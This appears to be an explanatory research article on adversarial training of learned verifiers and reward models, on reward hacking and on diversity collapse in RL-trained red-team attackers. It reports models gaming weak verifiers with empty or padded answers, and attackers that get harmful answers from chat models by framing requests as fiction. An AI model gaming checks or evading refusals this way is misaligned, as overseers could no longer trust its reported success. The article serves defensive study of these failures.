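# Does training against diverse adversaries make verifiers more generally robust?

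## What is narrow patching, and why might varied adversaries prevent it?

A verifier is a system that checks whether an answer or a piece of work is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a script that runs a test suite or compares a final answer with an answer key. Others are learned verifiers, which are trained models, usually language models, that read the work and return a verdict or a score. A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution, and a rule then combines the step scores into one. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

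The verifier errors that matter here are false positives, meaning wrong work that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that learned verifiers lean towards accepting. They cite a measurement by Cai and colleagues in which a language model checking competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Developers can collect such cases and retrain the verifier to reject them. Narrow patching occurs when this retraining stops the known exploits but the verifier's other weaknesses remain. One proposed remedy is to attack the verifier in many different ways, so that the retraining covers more of its weaknesses.

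### Why training against a verifier rewards finding its mistakes

A common training method for reasoning models, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem it cannot solve, and the verifier rejects seven and wrongly accepts one. The accepted answer gets $A \approx 2.6$ and the others get about $-0.4$. A correct answer in its place would have produced the same numbers, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

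Random checker errors mostly slow learning down, but if some feature of an answer reliably produces a false positive, the model can learn to include that feature. In one of the surveyed arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues planted a checker error that a single keyword could trigger. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

This also happens with errors that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weak learned verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. At regular checkpoints, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end, so by then the model was not meeting most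 of the criteria it was newly credited for. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb, which is much better but still a lot of false credit.

The stronger models in that experiment are not ground truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by having a model explain access-control decisions, a task for which a program can compute the true score exactly. They trained the model against a deliberately flawed programmatic verifier that checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient but ignored any irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940.

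### The adversarial training loop

Developers can try to find a verifier's mistakes before a model in training does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a full worked example in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used a four-step loop to defend reward models, which score how good a chatbot's reply is and are closely related to verifiers.

1. **Attack.** They train a separate language model, the attacker, by reinforcement learning. Its reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is a weight above 1. The formula applies only if $R_1$ beats the average score of ordinary replies to the same prompt. The attacker therefore looks for text that the target overrates and the other model thinks is terrible.
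2. **Label.** They mark the successful attacks as rejected and pair each one with an ordinary reply marked as preferred.
3. **Retrain.** They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. **Attack again.** They train a new attacker against the new reward model and repeat.

Labelling is the weak point, because the method depends on knowing that an attack really is bad work, and here the second reward model makes that judgement. If both models overrate the same kind of text, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

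The loop did help. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. But the team stopped after two rounds because their own attack no longer succeeded, which could mean either that the reward model had no weaknesses left or that its remaining weaknesses were ones this attack doesn't target. Their results weakly suggest the second explanation. Using well over 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, and the team suspects this happened because the examples were "not very diverse", so the reward model overfitted to them.

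A more direct sign of narrow patching comes from Li, Wu and Liu's AdvJudge-Zero experiments, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey. After a language model that judged answers was retrained on exploits found by a search, it produced an average of 42 false positives during reinforcement learning, down from 655, and the training collapses caused by false positives disappeared. A fresh search for exploits of the same general type then found some that got between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers accepted. The retraining helped, but the repair was much less complete than the fall from 655 to 42 suggests. Few defences have been tested even this thoroughly, and according to the survey, most had faced only one kind of error.

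### A verifier with four weaknesses

Suppose a learned verifier for mathematics has exactly four weaknesses. The severity of each is how much the verifier's score for wrong work rises when an attack exploits that weakness.

| Weakness | What the verifier lets through | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | a theorem applied where its conditions fail | 0.9 |
| B | a proof by cases with one case missing | 0.6 |
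| C | a wrong conversion of units | 0.3 |
| D | a rounding error carried forward | 0.1 |

The worst case is the largest severity still open, at first 0.9. An attacker that simply maximises the score will settle on A. Suppose the developers repair A perfectly and nothing else changes. The worst case is now

$$\max(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) = 0.6$$

Replaying the old attacks will give a success rate of zero, but the true worst-case success rate has fallen by only a third. Training against a thousand differently worded attacks on A would not have lowered it further. Variety doesn't automatically help either. A set of attacks that covers A, C and D closes three of the four weaknesses but still leaves the worst-case success rate at 0.6.

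The harm a verifier's weakness does depends both on how severe it is and on how easily a model finds it during training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a flawed programmatic verifier, and compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One repair removed an error that the verifier accepted on every problem. The other removed scattered errors, each specific to one problem. After training, the first repair gave higher true accuracy, by 8 points at the learning rate a practitioner would probably have chosen and by 38 points at a larger one. This is a toy setting with planted errors, but the number of errors a repair removes is probably a poor guide to its value in other settings too.

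### The prover–verifier game

What one would like is a verifier that rejects wrong work no matter who produced it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the precise form of this wish from complexity theory and built a training game around it. A prover, which is powerful and untrusted, sees a yes-or-no problem $x$ and sends a message $z$. A verifier, which is weaker and trusted, reads both and answers. With $y$ the correct answer and $p_v$ the verifier's probabilities, the two players minimise

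$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)]$$

In words, the verifier gains by being right and the prover gains by getting a "yes", true or not. On problems where "yes" is correct the two cooperate. On the others the prover is an adversary. The game has two goals:

- **Completeness:** there is a prover that can always convince the verifier of "yes" when "yes" is correct.
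- **Soundness:** there is no prover that can get a "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Any evaluation of a repair therefore has to measure both.

The order of play matters. Anil and colleagues prove that if the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best option is to send messages that carry no information, so no checking develops. If the verifier sees the particular problem before choosing its strategy, it can memorise the answer. When the verifier commits first and the problem comes afterwards, the verifier has to choose a rule that works against the prover's best reply, and the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

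They also recognised that a verifier could look good without checking anything, by learning some accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers. This would be a form of narrow patching. To test for it, they froze the trained verifiers and attacked them again, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. On two toy tasks, precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that were correct) stayed at 0.99 or above, while verifiers trained alongside a purely cooperative prover scored 0.0 under the same attacks. They warned, however, that there might still be wrong proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find.

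That warning applies to every experiment of this type, because soundness is a claim about all provers and an experiment can only try some. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one language model defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions before a smaller model acting as verifier. The verifier accepted 6.1% of them under a naive strategy and 9.1% under a more calculating one. The paper notes that these rates cover those two strategies and do not bound what an adaptive prover could do. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) builds on a version of the game that OpenAI trained on school mathematics. It reports that the deceptive model needed more training steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first. The verifier had become harder for that kind of attacker to fool, but this result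 does not show how it would do against another kind.

### The argument for diversity

The case for varied adversaries rests on three premises:

- Training changes a verifier mainly on the attacks it has seen and on close relatives of those.
- One adversary shows the verifier only a few of its weaknesses.
- More varied adversaries would show it more of them.

If all three hold, a verifier trained against varied adversaries should have fewer weaknesses left. The argument also depends on the labels being right and on the extra training not making the verifier reject correct work.

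Training a verifier against one kind of attack seems to protect it against similar attacks, but often does little against a different family of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on reward models and two kinds of search-ranking model. Training a reward model against word swaps chosen using its gradients cut the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, and that of crude typing-error edits from 93.3% to 73.7%. It barely changed the success rate of inserted irrelevant sentences (2.33% to 2.04%), whereas training on such insertions cut that rate to 0.03%. The separation between families also varied by system. Insertion training gave reward models some protection against edits, but did not do so for rerankers, one of the two kinds of ranking model.

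Measuring how many weaknesses one adversary reveals requires sorting its exploits by underlying fault and counting the faults. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) offers a suggestive case. Its attacker rewrites a correct step from a solution. The attacker earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. After training, the process reward model still missed errors where a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. The team guesses that the attacker struggled to produce errors of that type, and proposes adding more adversaries with different roles. They did not test this guess by training an attacker that could produce such errors and seeing whether the gap closed.

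To test fairly whether varied adversaries reveal more weaknesses, researchers would need to give the attackers equal budgets, count the distinct weaknesses they find, and then run new attacks on each repaired verifier. Counting attacks that look different is much easier but could be badly misleading, because a thousand rewordings of an attack on weakness A would still reveal only one weakness.

A rival view holds that variety is unnecessary because one strong adversary teaches the verifier a general habit of checking. This seems to have happened in one of the toy tasks of Anil and colleagues, where the prover named a location in an image and the verifier learned to look there and check whether the right shape was present. No prover can fool a verifier that follows this rule, but it is much less clear whether such a simple rule exists for a page of mathematics. The results of Juneja and colleagues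 give the rival view some support, since a process reward model trained only on mathematics also helped on science problems. With its guidance, one solver reached 63.0%, against 61.8% with the best earlier process reward model. In one chemistry problem, it caught a missing unit conversion. But the gain is small, and the solver's errors were honest mistakes, which are a milder test than a new attacker. The model also wasn't trained against strictly a single adversary, because the wrong steps in its training data came from past versions of the attacker as well as the current one.

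The rival view and the premise that training changes only what the verifier has seen cannot both be right about the same verifier, and the four-weakness example suggests a way to test them. One could train the verifier only on attacks against weakness A, then measure weakness B with an attacker built to exploit it. If B is still at 0.6, varied adversaries could help reduce it, but if B has dropped to 0.1 without the verifier seeing any attacks on it, they have little left to fix.

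## Why do trained attackers settle on a few exploits?

The case for varied adversaries assumes that a single adversary reveals only a few of a verifier's weaknesses. For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, the mathematics suggests this is true and experiments mostly support it, although the most relevant measurements come from attacks on chat models. Training attackers this way goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who trained one language model to provoke toxic replies from another, using a toxicity classifier to compute the reward. By 2024, other researchers were adding rewards for novelty.

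Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train attackers to get harmful answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model. The reward did not include novelty. After 200 training steps, one attacker succeeded 84% of the time, but it presented almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. This narrowing onto a few kinds of attack is usually called collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced it with the same attacker model against a different defender, then ran a second study to look for the cause.

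### A reward for success gives no credit for a second exploit

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the attacker writes attack $i$, and $r_i$ the average reward for that attack. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward:

$$J = \sum_i p_i \, r_i$$

If the reward for attacking the previous section's verifier equals the severity of the weakness exploited, an attacker that only exploits A earns 0.9. If it splits its attacks evenly between A and B, it earns 0.75, and if it covers all four weaknesses evenly, it earns 0.475. The attacker would therefore lose almost half its reward by showing the developers the other three weaknesses. If A and B were equally severe, every mixture of the two would earn the same reward, so the attacker would have no reason to keep or drop B.

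In practice training tends to drop one of them anyway. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an idealised learner that picks from a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of $J$. With $\bar r$ as the current average reward, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) - p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

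The equation multiplies each term by the attack's current probability, so when two attacks work equally well, the more common one increases its lead. Suppose the attacker writes one attack 10% of the time and another 5% of the time, both always succeed, and everything else fails. The average reward is 0.15, and the right-hand side is $0.85 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.0425$. The odds favoring the first attack start at 2 to 1 and keep growing. They grow more slowly as the failed attacks disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward of 1 that both attacks earn, but nothing in the objective reverses the growth.

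The same equation lets a weak exploit crowd out a strong one. Suppose 20% of the attacker's early attempts exploit B and 2% exploit A, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.138, which gives

$$0.20 \times (0.6 - 0.138) = 0.092 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02 \times (0.9 - 0.138) = 0.015$$

for B and A respectively. B pulls further ahead even though A is the more serious weakness. With exact gradients and unlimited time A should still win in the end. A real attacker learns from samples, though, and might stop writing attacks on A long before that happens. The exploit that a trained attacker settles on is therefore not reliably the worst one available.

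### What a penalty for leaving the starting model does

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. With $p^0_i$ as the starting probabilities, the attacker now maximises

$$\sum_i p_i \, r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p^0_i}$$

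To find the best distribution, one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero:

$$r_i - \beta\left(\log\frac{p_i}{p^0_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*_i \propto p^0_i \, \exp(r_i/\beta)$$

This is a standard result, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Dividing the expression for one attack by the expression for another gives their odds, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) does for image generators:

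$$\frac{p^*_1}{p^*_2} = \frac{p^0_1}{p^0_2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose two attacks are equally likely at the start, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.005, the weight in Tava's experiments. The exponent is $0.1/0.005 = 20$, so the odds at the optimum favor the first attack by $e^{20}$ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would be about 2.7 to 1.

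Juneja and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a process reward model, draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They argue that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every attack some probability. The proof is correct, but an attack with a probability of one in 485 million will never turn up in training. In practice, the penalty's effect depends on how large $\beta$ is, and a large value can hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model learning to solve problems. At 0.3, the model kept most of its variety on a planning task and still solved 82.5% of the problems within eight tries. On a mathematical task, the same weight left it solving only 20.7% within eight tries, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed earlier solutions instead.

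The figure of 485 million is an illustration, not a forecast. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attacks. This doubles differences in reward when half the attacks in a group succeed and more than quadruples them when 5% do, so no single value of $\beta$ describes the trade-off. Tava's training procedure also applies the penalty token by token, to text the attacker wrote before the update, which only approximates a penalty on whole attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, at which the effect in the formula looks fairly mild, but their attacker still collapsed.

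A more basic problem is that the example treats each attack as a single text that succeeds by chance 60% or 50% of the time. The defender in Tava's experiments always writes its most likely answer, so a given text should either always work or always fail until the defender changes. A kind of attack with a 60% success rate is then a large collection of texts, of which 60% work. The penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every working text by the same factor, $e^{200}$, so the odds between the two kinds are 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2 to 1. On this reading, the best possible attacker would be almost as varied as the starting model.

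If so, the cause of collapse must be how training changes the attacker. Sinha and colleagues' equation is one candidate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests another, for rewards that are either pass or fail. The ideal distribution spreads over all the outputs that pass, but a real network cannot represent it exactly. When $\beta$ is small, any gain in the pass rate matters more than staying close to the starting model, and the policies with the highest pass rates that a network can reach tend to repeat a few outputs that reliably pass. This prediction is qualitative, but it probably explains attacker collapse better than the $e^{20}$ calculation does.

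### How much variety does an attacker lose?

Tava's first study followed three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged whether the defender's answers were harmful, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on a sample of the successful attacks to prefer a short refusal.

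To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a vector, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of the original diversity that remains.

Diversity first rose in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, but by the final checks it had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 across the three runs. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender rose from almost nothing to 85%, 58% and 77%. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63% of the successes in the last three updates did. The mix of successful attacks varied between runs. In one run this framing supplied 79% of the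 late successes, while in another four kinds of attack each supplied between 17% and 32%, though measured diversity fell by about the same amount in both.

Some of the loss of diversity may come from attack length. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and the vectors of long texts tend to lie closer together. Comparing only attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still clear loss. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen below the chosen threshold of 0.75 in every run, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat too optimistic. None of the earlier readings, at rounds 4 and 8 of 12, had been below that threshold. Even so, the three runs used different random seeds and finished within 0.02 of each other, which is fairly strong evidence that this set-up produces collapse.

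### Where does the narrowing come from?

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, considered six possible causes:

- **Defender adaptation:** the defender learns to refuse some attacks, which leaves fewer that work.
- **Success edge:** some attacks work better than others whatever the training does, and any learner that follows success will drift towards them.
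- **Reward reinforcement:** updates make successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the effect builds on itself.
- **Row cap:** each update uses at most 512 attacks, and this sample might be lopsided.
- **Update size:** a few very large updates might throw the attacker into a narrow region that it is slow to leave.
- **Measurement:** the diversity score might fall for reasons such as length while the strategies stay as varied as before.

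Tava compared three versions of the training loop. The first trained the defender along with the attacker, as before. The second froze the defender, and the third trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity left at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity left at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
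| Attacks that succeed at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Diversity left when 40–50% of attacks succeed | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Diversity left when 50–60% of attacks succeed | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Late attacks that share the commonest opening | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender than against a co-trained one, which suggests that defender adaptation is not the main cause of the narrowing. Diversity in the frozen-defender run dropped below 0.75 at iteration 10, six iterations earlier than in the co-trained run, but by iteration 24 the two runs were almost equally diverse. A defender that keeps changing seems to delay collapse, perhaps because it keeps countering the exploit the attacker currently uses most.

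Comparing the runs at equal success matters because an attacker that has learned little has had little chance to settle on a few exploits. This largely explains the diversity of 0.995 for the run with the halved learning rate, measured when only 16% of that attacker's attempts were succeeding. Once its success reached 40–60%, its diversity was well below that of the co-trained attacker. The gap between the frozen and co-trained runs remains in that range, although each figure averages only one to four checkpoints. Above 70% success, the gap nearly disappears, with averages of 0.51 and 0.55.

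The row cap does not explain the narrowing, because the sampled attacks were as diverse as the full set. Large updates were not necessary either, since the run with the halved learning rate had only small ones and still lost about 30% of its diversity. Large updates may have made the frozen run narrow sooner, though, because its largest ones came in the first two iterations. Part of the measured fall is due to length. After Tava adjusted for it, the diversity values at iteration 24 were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, in the order of the table. The adjustment removes roughly half the loss in the run with the halved learning rate.

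That leaves the success edge and reward reinforcement, which could easily work together. Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbour among the previous iteration's attacks on the same request. In all three runs, attacks up to iteration 12 succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if their neighbour had succeeded. This advantage did not noticeably shrink after a defender update. Successful attacks had only 70–93% of the spread of attacks in general, and they were already less varied in the first iteration. Each update to the attacker therefore favoured a narrower set of attacks than it had just written.

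By the last four iterations, more than 80% of the attacks in the co-trained and frozen runs began with the same four words. Late in the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, while the others, which the attacker had nearly stopped using, still succeeded 52% of the time. GRPO helps explain this narrowing because it compares each attack with the rest of its group. If most attacks in a group are of a kind that succeeds 62% of the time, an attack of a kind that succeeds 52% of the time gets a negative advantage on average, and training makes it rarer. Developers who repaired the defender using only the last few batches would see very few of these less common attacks.

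Tava presents this account as likely but not demonstrated. Each version of the loop ran once, with one random seed. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet by then their diversity already differed by 0.16. Tava's three earlier runs, all with a co-trained defender, had diversity between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, so 0.891 looks unusually high and the true delay may be shorter than six iterations. The defender updates were small, at about 12 optimiser steps each, and larger ones might change the result.

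Tava also did not vary the reward, which would directly test reinforcement. In the earlier runs, the kinds of attack that did well in one iteration were barely more common in the next, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. A single classifier labeled which attacks succeeded, and nobody checked its labels by hand, so the success edge might partly reflect that classifier's biases. The defender was a chat model learning to refuse harmful requests, which is quite different from checking a proof.

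### A study in which better attackers were more varied

One result appears to contradict this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker against several chat models. The best version reached an 85% success rate on the goals it had trained on, up from 34% without training. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more diverse successful attacks.

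But this compares different trained attackers with each other, whereas Tava followed individual attackers through training. Padmakumar and colleagues also compared their attackers with the untrained model and found that its successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not automatically improve diversity. The drop was small, though, while Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their diversity.

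The most likely reason is that Padmakumar and colleagues supplied much of the variety themselves. For each harmful goal, another model proposed specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise the request. Each prompt to the attacker combined one example with one disguise, and the training set contained 36,220 such prompts. The attacks tended to follow these suggestions. Tava's prompts left the choice of strategy to the attacker, so it could use the same framing every time.

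The diversity measure may also have made the stronger attackers look more varied. It counted only successful attacks, and an attacker that succeeds on more of its prompts will have successes with more examples and disguises, even if its repertoire is no wider.

Their early experiments, which trained an attacker on a single goal with a simple program as the judge, fit the collapse account better. For the goal of producing malicious software, the program only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which was often enough. Attacks in these runs were simpler than those from the later model. Together, the results suggest that success and variety can rise together when something outside the attacker keeps forcing it to try different things. They are weak evidence that an attacker would stay varied without that pressure.

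### Is there collapse in attacks on learned verifiers?

There is good evidence that models trained against a learned verifier settle on very few exploits, but most of it comes from models that were supposed to be solving problems. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94.26% of a model's outputs became the same short phrase, an introduction to reasoning with no reasoning after it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), most exploits against a learned mathematics verifier followed two patterns, a single symbol and a long string of gibberish, and the training run eventually broke down. Models can also settle on a few exploits against programmatic verifiers. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learning to write formally verified programs soon converged on short, nearly identical outputs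 that technically satisfied weak specifications.

The most systematic study is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026). They added 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols and bare claims to be correct, to the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at different rates. They then trained the model on mathematics problems with one of seven learned verifiers as the only reward. Before each run, they calculated the exposure of each kind of empty answer, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the verifier accepted it.

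Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the verifier accepted most often spread first in only 6 of those 12 runs. This is close to what Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts, since it also multiplies the reward by the current probability. A model can therefore fail to exploit a verifier's worst weakness because it rarely produces the pattern that would reveal it.

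In each run, one pattern accounted for nearly all the exploitation. Only one or two of the 14 patterns took off, and almost all the others with enough exposure to take off lost to a pattern with more. In a few runs, a second pattern that the verifier accepted more often later overtook the first. The losing exploits still worked. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a rule blocking the winning pattern, a crude kind of repair, another pattern took over in both. The blocks delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps out of 300.

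These runs had no KL penalty, and in most of them the seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without seeding, the model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, and the unseeded runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore much better evidence about which exploit becomes dominant than about how often exploitation happens naturally.

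There is little evidence about adversaries trained specifically to fool a learned verifier. Juneja and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues only suspected that their own attacks lacked variety, and nobody seems to have tracked how varied such an attacker's attacks are after each update, as Tava did for attacks on a chat model. The equations above do not depend on what the defender is, so collapse can be expected here too. It is still unknown how quickly it would happen and how many of a verifier's weaknesses the attacker would reveal first.

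## When do two attacks count as different?

Most studies measure the diversity of a set of attacks by comparing their texts. This captures surface diversity (variety in wording, topic or form) but can miss weakness diversity (variety in the weaknesses the attacks exploit). A hundred attacks on weakness A of the four-weakness verifier could misuse a hundred different theorems, from geometry to probability, and still reveal only that one weakness.

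Something like this probably happens with real verifiers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested learned verifiers on ten replies with no real content, including bare punctuation and single words in other languages. GPT-4o had false positive rates of up to 35% on punctuation alone. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), attributes these errors to the verifier's tendency to solve the question itself instead of assessing the answer it was given. If that is right, the ten replies exploit a single weakness.

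In software testing, inputs that are counted as different can trigger the same bug. Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took 57,142 crashing inputs for one program, all of which the fuzzing tools had counted as unique, and ran them on 812 later versions to see which code change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes stopped all but about a hundred of the crashes. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for only two. One of the two fuzzers compared found far more "unique" crashes than the other but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant.

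### What the usual measures miss

Suppose an attacker writes these three pieces of wrong work for the four-weakness verifier:

| Attack | Text | Weakness exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 2.54 m rod is 25.4 cm so ten rods measure 254 cm | C (wrong unit conversion) |
| 2 | A 2.54 m rod is 250 cm so ten rods measure 2500 cm | D (rounding error carried forward) |
| 3 | Since each plank weighs 3 kg which equals 300 grams seven planks together weigh 2100 grams | C (wrong unit conversion) |

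**Word overlap.** The most common measure of this type is Self-BLEU. BLEU scores how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in a set of reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses the rest of the collection $V$ as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{BLEU}(t,\ V \setminus \{t\})$$

A lower Self-BLEU means more variety, so *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU, computed on single words, as its main measure of diversity. Attacks 1 and 2 share 11 of their 13 words, so they score $1 - 11/13 = 0.15$. Attacks 1 and 3 have no words in common and score 1. The measure therefore rates attacks 1 and 3, which exploit the same weakness, as far more diverse than attacks 1 and 2, which exploit different ones. The score also depends on the size of the collection, because a text is more likely to share words with the others when there are more of them. *Query-Efficient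 Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore averages the score over 100 random subsets of equal size.

**Embedding distance.** Like Tava, many researchers use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then average the distances between the vectors, usually the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle). *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports this along with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct texts in a collection. Embeddings can place a paraphrase near the original even when the two share no words, but they also depend strongly on topic, so a text about planks will probably be far from one about rods. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that texts with varied embeddings do not necessarily use varied styles of attack.

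The number of clusters the vectors form looks like a count of weaknesses, but it depends heavily on the method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, clustered the errors of models that classify Android apps. When they changed how they compressed the vectors, average cluster quality fell from 0.87 to −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

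**Strategy labels.** People or a language model can also sort attacks into named categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests AI agents, labels each successful attack by the harm it causes, the method it uses and where it enters the system. One of its two summary measures is the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two attacks drawn at random belong to different categories:

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

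Here $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category $k$. Even if the labels matched the weaknesses, the index would leave out severity. A collection split evenly between A and B scores 0.5, as does one split evenly between C and D. But perfectly repairing A and B lowers the worst case to 0.3, while perfectly repairing C and D leaves it at 0.9. Labels also often don't match the weaknesses, since two attacks that cause different kinds of harm can easily rely on the same fault.

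### Testing for a shared weakness by repair

A better test is to repair one weakness and see which attacks stop working. *FuzzerAid* (2022), a tool for grouping software crashes, relies on a similar rule that two crashing inputs have the same bug if one minimal patch stops both crashes. Developers could repair a learned verifier by retraining it on attacks that misapply a theorem, then measure how far the success rate falls for attacks that leave out a case. They should also hold back some of the theorem attacks from training, because if those still succeed, the repair has failed and the result for missing cases is uninformative.

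If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the success rates of the repaired group and the other group before retraining, and $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ are the rates afterwards, one way to express the result is

$$\text{spillover} = \frac{1 - s'_2/s_2}{1 - s'_1/s_1}$$

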